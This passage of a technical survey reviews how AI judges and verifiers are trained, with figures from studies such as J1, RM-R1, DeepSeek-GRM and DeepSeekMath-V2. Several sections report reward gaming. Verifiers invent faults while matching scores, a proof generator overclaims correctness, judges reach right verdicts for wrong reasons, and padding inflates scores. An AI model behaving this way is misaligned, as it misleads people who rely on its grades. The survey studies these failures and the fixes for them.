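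To train with rationales, the researchers had the model write its own and checked which ones ended in the right choice. Fine-tuning on only the successful rationales did not improve accuracy. The fine-tuned model scored 67.4 per cent on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training collection, against 67.8 per cent for the same model with only a prompt. Using the failures as well raised accuracy to 73.9 per cent. For this, the researchers paired each rationale that led to the right choice with one that led to the wrong choice, and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other.

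That only matched the scalar models and the judge that output a label without a rationale, which all scored 73 to 74 per cent. But on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, the DPO judge scored 81.9 per cent, compared with 78.9 for the judge without rationales and less for the scalar models.

The contrast was sharper with a second training collection, UltraInteract, which contains mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs from this collection, scalar models were right about 94 per cent of the time and the DPO judge 90.2 per cent. But on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance, while the judge without rationales scored 70.8 per cent, the untrained model 76.6 and the DPO judge 87.2. So the scalar models had learned the training collection better but generalized less well to new problems. On the other parts of RewardBench,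 however, the DPO judge scored 75.0 per cent, three points below the untrained model.

Mahan and colleagues also compared sources of rationales for training. They told a model the correct choice and asked it to justify that choice. Training on these justifications matched DPO on pairs like those in training, but left the judge worse on RewardBench than it was before training. GPT-4's rationales were also a poor starting point. A judge trained on them scored 62.9 per cent on UltraFeedback after one round, and further rounds on its own rationales raised this to 71.7 per cent. The researchers guess that a model learns badly from text it would not have written itself.

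*Generative Verifiers* is a partial counterexample, since Gemma learned well from Gemini's rationales. One possible reason is that a reference solution shows the model writing the rationale where the error is, while a model given only the correct choice may have to invent a reason for it.

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the scalar output but placed it after a written critique. Their model reads a request and one response and writes a critique. An added component then computes a score from all three. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on critiques from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The fine-tuned model then wrote new critiques of every response in the training set. Finally, the researchers trained the score on these new critiques, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus a weighted loss that preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

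Accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher than that of ordinary scalar models at 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. The second stage was essential. When the researchers trained the score on Llama-405B's critiques instead, accuracy fell significantly, because at test time the score has to rely on the model's own critiques. This agrees with what Mahan and colleagues found about rationales written by another model.

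The method gained less when used to choose responses. With 16 candidates, it raised the win rate over a fixed opponent by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. Llama-405B both labeled the training pairs and judged this test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues also object that a separate scalar output prevents joint training on solving and checking, and that the critiques were not filtered for correctness.

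### A verdict after every step

All these judges give one verdict on a whole response. Scalar verifiers are trained just as coarsely, even when they predict a score at every token. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), every token in a solution has the same target, based on whether the whole solution is correct, and only the last token's score is used. These targets don't show where a solution went wrong. A process reward model is instead trained on a label for every step.

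*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a simple generative method. After each step, the model predicts a special token for "error" or "no error". The probability of "no error" is the step's score, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. A single step with a probability of 0.1 therefore limits the solution's score to at most 0.1, as intended. But ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of only 0.60, so long solutions are penalized even when no step looks wrong.

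Step labels are hard to get. PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains several hundred thousand human-checked labels. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, replaces this human work with sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the method cuts a solution off after a step, has a model complete the solution N times, and labels the step with the share of completions that reach the reference answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the label is 0.75. The trained verifier then outputs a "good" or "bad" token at a tag that marks each step. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses this verifier as one of several scorers.

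Sampling measures how likely a model is to succeed after a step, which is not quite whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a mistake, and on a hard problem it may fail after a perfectly good step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, found many wrong steps whose completions sometimes succeeded. Their remedy is to compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

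progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if the success rate of completions after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. If 60 per cent of completions reach the right answer before a step and 30 per cent still do after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step gets a negative label. Requiring every step to improve the success rate made the verifier worse.

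GenPRM also writes a rationale for each step, including a short program. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text before the model gives its verdict. Arithmetic errors that might get past a written check will usually show up in this output. A step's score is again the probability of "Yes", averaged over several rationales.

The open reasoning model QwQ-32B generated the training data by writing rationales and programs for solutions to MATH problems. Zhao and colleagues discarded a solution if QwQ's verdict on any step disagreed with the label from sampling, which removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first faulty step in a solution, GenPRM with 7 billion parameters, averaging over several rationales, beat a scalar process model with 72 billion.

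Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested how little labeled data such a verifier needs. They took reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought, and fine-tuned them on only 1,000 rationales, containing about 8,000 step labels. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the rationales while checking solutions from PRM800K. The researchers kept a rationale only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it wasn't too long. For comparison, they trained a scalar verifier from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K.

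ThinkPRM, the generative verifier, beat the other verifier on ProcessBench by up to 8 points of F1, a score that combines results on faulty and sound solutions. Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM also did better in other subjects. When each verifier chose among sampled responses, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on graduate-level physics and 4.5 points on programming. The physics set has only 86 questions, so the lead there is about seven questions.

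Before fine-tuning, reasoning models made poor verifiers because they often gave no readable verdict. They ignored the solution and solved the problem themselves, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the F1 of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by more than 70 points. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model mainly learned to finish checking the solution and give its verdict in the right format.

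Khalifa and colleagues also tested the weakness that the songwriter example showed. They built another training set with a filter like GenRM's, which checked only whether the final verdict was right and ignored the step labels. This filter kept 128,000 rationales, compared with 65,000 for the stricter one, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. This shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound rationale. It doesn't show how well the full GenRM recipe would have done, because the test copied GenRM's filter but not its reference solutions.

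ThinkPRM also has faults. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and after it rejects one step, it is more likely to reject later ones, even if they are correct.

Developers now choose among these formats and combine them. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three variants by next-token prediction on data from the same 8,000 problems, and the simplest outputs only "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads a proof and writes its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole proof. If the verifier labels any step incorrect, its verdict must also be "incorrect", or the output earns no reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, however, trains its verifiers without rationales, which is easier to justify when the verifier has a reference answer and little reasoning to do.

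### Generative and scalar models since 2025

The case for generative verifiers is strongest when the task is to find errors in reasoning or to rank responses unlike those in training. ThinkPRM's lead over a scalar model with the same base and about 90 times as many labels is good evidence of this. ThinkPRM did better partly because the base model had already learned to reason at length, and a scalar output doesn't use that ability. However, generative verifiers need more computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for scalar verifiers on the ground that they need one pass per solution, while a generative verifier writes many long rationales.

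When the score serves as a reward for training another model, the advantage of generative verifiers over scalar ones has been much smaller. *SHE* (2025) compared the two in training a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search. On 13,000 samples, the trained model's F1, averaged over the categories, was 77.04 without a reward model, 77.31 with a scalar one and 77.66 with a generative one. Chance alone moves an accuracy near 77 per cent by about 0.4 points in a sample of that size, so the 0.35-point difference is weak evidence that the generative reward model was better.

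Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *RRC*. They trained a scalar model and a generative model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was significantly better at picking the preferred response on two test sets, one of them JudgeBench. Most of this advantage disappeared when they used each model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. They call the result preliminary, but it agrees with two earlier studies they cite.

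They blame the verdict token. A rationale concentrates the verdict probabilities, as it does for prompted judges, so the preferred response gets a probability close to 1 whether it is slightly better or far better. A reward should distinguish these cases, since the policy learns from differences in reward. The verdict token's probability mostly reflects the model's confidence in its choice, which can be high even when the difference is tiny. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) similarly argues that the yes-or-no decisions of generative verifiers in general are too coarse to guide training well.

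GRAM, a generative reward model from 2025, avoids this problem by predicting the label directly, without a rationale. Its probabilities stay spread out, but it loses the reasoning that made generative judges attractive. Wang, Zhu and colleagues keep the rationale and ignore the probability. Their judge compares the policy's responses to the same request in pairs, and each response's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. With four responses, each can win 0, 1, 2 or 3 comparisons. If the verdicts are circular, the method drops the ones with the least support in repeated runs. Using this reward instead of token probabilities raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent.

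## How does reinforcement learning teach a judge to reason?

Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only correct verdicts as labels, whereas imitation learning needs good rationales for the judge to copy. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the label. Training then makes the rationales that led to correct verdicts more likely. At least four groups published judges trained this way in April and May 2025.

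### The basic recipe

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li et al., 2026) uses a simple version of the method. The judge reads a mathematics problem and a solution, writes a commentary, and ends with a verdict of 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the solution's label and 0 if it doesn't. The label comes from comparing the solution's final answer with the known one. The commentary isn't graded, but the algorithm treats it and the verdict as a single text, so the reward applies to both.

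The algorithm is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The judge writes several assessments of the same input, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight assessments reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right assessment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes assessments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from them, so Duo and colleagues drop such groups during training. They also use equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, so that the judge can't get a higher reward by favoring one verdict.

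One study trained a model to judge first, with the aim of making it a better problem solver. After 145 training steps on judging and 105 on solving, the model averaged 79.8 per cent on five mathematics tests. After 250 steps of solving alone, the same model averaged 76.1 per cent and wrote longer outputs, averaging 23,400 tokens compared with 14,800. GenRM's training had shown a similar benefit from learning to check solutions.

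### DeepSeek-GRM

For open-ended requests, the label is a known preference between responses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose judge built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Given a request and one or more responses, it first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that request. It then critiques the responses based on these principles and scores each one from 1 to 10. Because every response gets its own score, the same format works for one response, a pair or a longer list.

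A preliminary experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, untrained Gemma was right 59.1 per cent of the time without principles, 64.0 per cent with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0 per cent with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The filter kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the known right choice, so the last figure indicates how much good principles could help rather than what a model can achieve by itself. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

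In the first of two training stages, a model makes several attempts at judging the responses to each request, and the researchers fine-tune the judge on some of these attempts. They discard attempts whose scores disagree with the known preference, and they drop a request altogether if every attempt was right. For requests that the model rarely judges correctly, they also try a prompt that reveals the best response, but the critiques written this way sometimes skip the reasoning, especially on mathematics and similar tasks.

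The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge's output earns +1 if it scores the best response higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie. When there is only one response, its score must equal the label. The researchers did not reward correct formatting, but used a stronger penalty for drifting from the model that entered this stage.

At test time, the judge writes up to 32 outputs for the same request, each with its own principles, and a program adds up the scores. A second model can first filter out weak outputs. This "meta RM" is a scalar reward model that has learned to predict whether an output's scores are correct. The program keeps the half of the outputs that it rates highest. An invented example with four outputs shows how this can change the result:

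| Output | Score for response A | Score for response B | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Sum of all four | 28 | 28 | |
| Sum of the two kept | 16 | 13 | |

Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over four sets of responses with known preferences. DeepSeek-GRM scored 68.8 per cent after the first training stage and 69.9 after reinforcement learning. An ordinary model judge that they built on Gemma and trained on compatible data scored 67.8. Voting over 32 DeepSeek-GRM outputs raised accuracy to 71.0, and adding the filter raised it to 72.8, compared with a reported 71.3 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning therefore added only 1.1 points to the accuracy of a single verdict, less than voting and filtering added together, but it also made voting more useful. Going from one vote to eight added 2.7 points for the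 fully trained judge, 1.5 for the judge after the first stage and 0.6 for the ordinary judge.

DeepSeek-GRM scored 2.4 points lower without principles, so they accounted for part of its result. It was weakest at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where it scored 63.2 per cent even with 32 votes and the filter, compared with 66.7 per cent for a scalar model trained on compatible data.

### Three judges from May 2025

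Three similar judges followed within weeks. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama models on artificial pairs of responses. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a judge to write a rubric or solve the problem before choosing a response. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges, called RRMs, trained on a much larger collection of pairs. The table shows one large version of each.

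| Judge | Starting model | Training pairs | Reward for a right / wrong choice | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 22,000, all artificial | 1 / 0 | 93.3 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Part of an 80,000-pair general collection, plus 8,000 on code and 10,000 on mathematics | +1 / −1 | 91.4 |
| RRM | Qwen-32B, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | About 420,000 | +1 / −1 | 91.2 |

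The last column is a poor basis for ranking them because J1 has more than twice as many parameters as the others, and its developers used RewardBench to decide which version to keep. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects small errors and ignores style, J1 scored 82.7 per cent and this version of RM-R1 scored 79.1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the 32-billion-parameter RRM at 73.1.

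The difference between the rewards matters less than it seems. If wrong verdicts in the earlier group of eight earned −1 instead of 0, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, but the advantages would still be 0.58 and −1.73. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts but preferred to train without it. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on one small test and fell by 6.3 on another, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the reward.

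J1 built its pairs of better and worse responses without human labels. For a chat request, a model wrote an altered version of the request and answered it, and that answer served as the worse response to the original. For example, a request for a vegan recipe might become a request for a vegetarian one. For a mathematics problem, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer.

The best evidence for reinforcement learning comes from comparing J1, a judge trained that way, with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO. On PPE, a large benchmark of chat preferences and of correct and incorrect answers, J1 scored 59.8 per cent and EvalPlanner 54.1 at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they scored 69.6 and 67.9. The larger J1 also beat DeepSeek-GRM, which scored 62.2. Whitehouse and colleagues credit that lead to their training method and data, but it is weaker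 evidence because Llama-3.3-70B, the model they started from, already scored 65.8 before their training.

They also trained the judge to give the same verdict whichever response came first. One version earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. This raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that the 8-billion-parameter model got right in both orders from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent. Another version scored each response separately from 0 to 10, and earned a reward if the better response got the higher score. Order can't affect this judge, which was right on 57.7 per cent of the pairs and gave tied scores on 8 per cent. At 70 billion parameters, however, both kinds of judge scored 60.0 on JudgeBench.

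RM-R1 first classifies each request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, and compares the responses. For reasoning, it solves the problem and checks the responses against its own solution. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full ability, so they first fine-tuned it on 8,700 rationales from stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, which were given the preferred response and asked to justify it. Mahan and colleagues had found that training on justifications written this way could make a judge worse on unfamiliar pairs. Chen and colleagues also worried that a judge trained only on such rationales would overfit to their patterns, so they then used reinforcement learning to counter this.

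The RM-R1 in the table averaged 81.2 per cent across three benchmarks, ahead of the best scalar model at 78.8. A version that started from a reasoning model was especially good at checking technical work, scoring 91.8 per cent in mathematics and 74.1 in code on RM-Bench, compared with about 73 and 63 for earlier judges.

Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs) were given no rationales to imitate, although their starting models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. To measure what the reasoning contributed, the developers trained a second judge, DirectJudge, from the same starting model and on the same data, but had it judge without writing a rationale.

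| RewardBench category | RRM-32B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard chat | 81.1 | 85.1 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Safety | 90.7 | 89.5 | 80.7 | 85.5 |
| Overall | 91.2 | 90.4 | 82.2 | 80.2 |

Reasoning helped the judge a great deal on problems that require working something out. Results in the other categories were mixed, and in two cases the judge did at least four points worse when it reasoned first.

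Since an RRM compares only two responses at a time, *Reward Reasoning Model* uses a knockout tournament to pick the best of many. Choosing among 32 responses takes 31 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 496. On three sets of knowledge and mathematics questions, RRM-32B chose a correct response 77.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56.0 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Grading proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2

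Comparing final answers doesn't work for mathematical proofs, because a proof may have no final answer and is judged on its reasoning. Models trained on final answers also judge proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious gaps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a judge that finds faults in proofs without a reference solution, and a proof-writing model trained with that judge.

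They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. The judge, which they call the verifier, lists the faults it finds and then assigns one of these scores. Its reward is

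R = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If the expert's score is 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for predicting 0, 0.5 for predicting 0.5, and 0 for predicting 1, the score for a perfect proof. The reward is also 0 if the output lacks the required format.

This reward doesn't discourage a verifier from inventing faults as long as its score is right. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that overlooks the division but objects to a sound step can also predict 0.5 and earn the full reward. Anyone who used its list of faults to repair the proof would change the sound step and leave the division uncorrected.

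Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which means judging the verifier's analysis as well as its score. Mathematicians graded a set of these analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the division example, the verifier's reward would now fall from 1 to 0 if the meta-verifier recognized that the fault was invented.

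With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to score well with, so part of the rise could come from analyses that earn higher scores without being any sounder.

### A reward for admitting errors

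The verifier's score then became the reward for the proof-writing model, the generator. A generator can check its own proof and revise it, but Shao and colleagues found that it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, and rewarded both:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-assigned score − proof score|) × quality of the self-analysis

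The verifier supplies the proof score and the quality score, and an output in the wrong format gets no reward. The values in the table are for an analysis with a quality score of 1.

| Proof score | Score the generator gives itself | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
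| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its faults and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. The generator therefore gains by reporting faults it can't fix, but it gains more by repairing the proof, because a sound proof earns at least 0.76 regardless of the analysis. In practice the penalty for overclaiming is often larger than in the fourth row, since an analysis that overlooks a real error should also get a lower quality score. However, the scheme depends on the verifier to catch errors. If the verifier misses one, a generator that overlooks the same error earns the full reward.

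### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Mathematicians could label them, but this took longer as the problems got harder. Shao and colleagues replaced them with repeated checks by the model:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The model assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
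3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or out of the dataset.

Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, but repeated analysis makes finding one more likely. If one analysis has a 10 per cent chance of finding a subtle fault, 32 independent analyses have about a 97 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But analyses from the same model aren't fully independent, and repetition won't reveal a fault that the model can't detect. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgments, and the researchers used no human labels in the last two rounds of training.

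### The competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
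| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

Other results in the paper depend on the verifier's grades. It graded the model's proofs for 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist and a comparison on 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to score well with this verifier and its competitors were not. The competition results don't have this bias.

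### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A problem similar to invented faults arises when a judge compares ordinary writing. The judge may choose the response that people prefer, but for reasons unrelated to theirs. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means that a model hides its aims during training. Their experiments show that this mismatch can occur, but not that the judge intends to deceive anyone.

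In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. Response A never names the product, exceeds the limit and uses hashtags. Response B avoids these faults but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Human experts preferred B and listed these four points. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. In its assessment, o3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name and matched three of the four points. The assessment by o3-mini matched none of them and praised B's emojis and its heading, which claims that the advertisements are under 100 characters.

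The researchers call the share of human reasons that a judge reproduces its rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits the experts' written explanations into separate points. The judge then lists its own reasons, and another model matches the two lists, pairing each reason with at most one other so that a vague remark can't count several times. Of 19 models released over about a year, the best scored only around 0.4. The score measures overlap with the experts' reasons, so a judge gets no credit for a good reason that they didn't mention. The test also limited judges to a short list, typically five reasons, while experts gave up to seven.

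Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and on creative writing from 0.24 to 0.17. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Checking details takes extra work and often doesn't change the verdict, so a reward based only on the verdict does little to encourage it.

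Their remedy resembles meta-verification, with human reasons in place of a meta-verifier's opinion. A wrong verdict still earns nothing. A right verdict earns the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, which rewards it for including the human reasons and putting them first:

average precision = sum of the precision at each matching reason / number of human reasons

The judge earns a higher reward when the reasons that match the experts' come earlier in its list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, two of which match. The reward adds up the precision at each match and divides by the number of expert reasons. If the matches come first and second, the precision is 1/1 and 2/2, and the reward is 2/4 = 0.5. If they come fourth and fifth, the precision is 1/4 and 2/5, and the reward is about 0.16. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge then gave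 verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

A judge built on the Qwen3-30B-A3B model scored 82.0 per cent on JudgeBench and 87.1 per cent on RM-Bench when trained with the combined reward, compared with 75.7 and 84.9 per cent when trained with a reward for verdicts alone. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on the kind of data used in training. The improvement transferred poorly to creative writing, where consistency was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the untrained model. The method also requires people's written reasons, which most preference datasets don't contain.

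### Judging one's own analyses

In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge to assess analyses without relying on reasons given by people. The judge writes several analyses of the same two responses, and the researchers pair one that reached the right verdict with one that didn't. The judge must then choose the better analysis. They mix 3,400 of these examples with 13,700 ordinary preference pairs and reward correct choices on both.

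At test time, the judge writes eight analyses. The program picks the one with the highest confidence as an anchor, where confidence is the average log-probability of the least probable tenth of an analysis's tokens. The judge then compares each of the other seven analyses with the anchor, and the final verdict is the most common one among those it prefers. If it prefers none of them, or their verdicts are tied, the program counts the anchor's verdict too. This takes 15 outputs, compared with eight for an ordinary vote.

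A judge with 4 billion parameters averaged 72.7 per cent accuracy across four benchmarks before training. Its accuracy rose to 73.5 per cent with preference pairs alone, 75.2 with the mixed data and 76.4 with the two-stage vote. The gain from 73.5 to 75.2 is the best evidence for training on analyses, because it requires no extra computation per verdict. The larger amount of data explains only part of this gain. When Qin and colleagues replaced the 3,400 analysis comparisons with the same number of extra preference pairs, the judge scored 79.1 per cent on two of the benchmarks, compared with 80.3 for the mixture.

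The judge also became less sensitive to the order of the responses. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 54.3 to 64.5 per cent. The paper's results show that this gain of 10.2 points is over the untrained model, although its summary describes it as an advantage over leading generative judges. The gain over the same model trained only on preference pairs was 4.8 points.

Unlike rationale consistency, this method still labels an analysis by its verdict, so an analysis that picks the right response for a bad reason can count as the better one. Comparing it with an analysis of the same pair that chose wrongly should reduce this problem when the wrong analysis contains a clear mistake.

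## Does the probability of a response show its quality?

The probability that a language model assigns to a response can be used to score the response, without asking the model to judge it. This takes a single pass through the model and doesn't require training the model as a judge. The method assumes that a good response is one the model would have been likely to write.

### Totals and averages

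Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, the log-probability of the response. Dividing it by the number of tokens T is called length normalization:

total = Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

mean = total / T

Only the total penalizes length as such, so the two measures can rank the same responses in opposite order:

| Response | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each | −1.12 | −0.22 |
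| Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each | −2.11 | −0.11 |

The short response has the higher total, with a probability of 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the long response, but the long response has the higher mean because each of its tokens was easier to predict.

Length normalization also introduces a weakness, because predictable padding raises the mean. If someone adds twenty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each to the five-token response, perhaps by repeating a phrase, its mean rises from −0.22 to −0.05, which is higher than that of either response in the table. Its total falls only slightly, from −1.12 to −1.32.

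### BARTScore and GPTScore

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) scores texts with BART, a pretrained model that generates one text from another. The score is the unweighted sum of the log-probabilities of one text's tokens given the other text. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the score as the average per token.

The score measures different things depending on which text is scored and which text the model is given. To check whether a summary is faithful, Yuan and colleagues computed its probability given the article. To check how much it covers, they computed the probability of a human-written summary given the summary being tested, since a summary with all the main points should make the human one easier to predict. For translations, they computed the probability of the translation given a human reference and of the reference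 given the translation, then averaged the two scores.

BARTScore was not trained on human ratings, yet it beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 tests. One test had 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary. BART gave the correct summary the higher score 68.4 per cent of the time, and 83.6 per cent after fine-tuning on news summaries, close to a human baseline of 83.9 per cent.

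On 239 summaries written by a version of BART itself, however, the scores had almost no correlation with human judgments of factual accuracy (0.01 before fine-tuning and 0.18 after). As with P(True), the model may give its own mistakes high scores, although the other metrics did no better on this set. Adding the words "such as" to translations from German raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.205 to 0.238, though those words have no obvious connection to quality. BARTScore was also worse at ranking systems that copy sentences from the article than systems that write new ones, probably because copied sentences are all easy to predict from the article, whether or not they are important.

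In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) added a grading criterion to the prompt. To score a summary's fluency, for example, they prompted the model to write a fluent and grammatical summary of the article, and used the log-probability it assigned to the existing summary as the score. They tested 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters.

Naming the criterion in the prompt helped only slightly. On SummEval, it raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence and from 0.313 to 0.322 for relevance. A summary's probability therefore seems to depend mostly on the same features, whichever quality the prompt names. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes helped more, raising the correlation for the fluency of translations from 0.111 to 0.160.

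A version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback was worse at scoring responses than an earlier version of the same size in most settings, although it was better at scoring summaries. On one set of dialogue ratings, its correlation with the ratings was 0.41 lower. Preference training makes verdict probabilities less reliable and may do the same to the probabilities of whole responses.

### Probable text that nobody wants

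The assumption that a more probable response is better fails most clearly for the most probable responses. Translation systems usually approximate the most probable translation with beam search, which extends a few promising candidates word by word and drops the rest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, that translation was empty. The BLEU score for word overlap was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search.

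A translation model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one, because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An empty translation consists of a single token that marks the end. If the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, a good translation of thirty tokens, with a probability of 0.7 each, is still less probable, at about 1 in 44,000. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was nearly always the most probable. Even with a larger and better model, it was the most probable for 25.8 per cent of the sentences.

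Length normalization reversed most of the drop in score. On about half of the sentences, exact search scored 27.2 without it and 36.4 with it. But ordinary beam search scored 37.0 without normalization, so finding the translation with the highest length-normalized score brought no benefit. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalization corrects the length but does not fix the model's underlying fault.

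In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be dull. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that good text has roughly the average log-probability of the model's own random samples. This average can be well below the maximum. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. A typical sequence has about 60 heads, but any particular sequence like that is far less probable than 100 heads.

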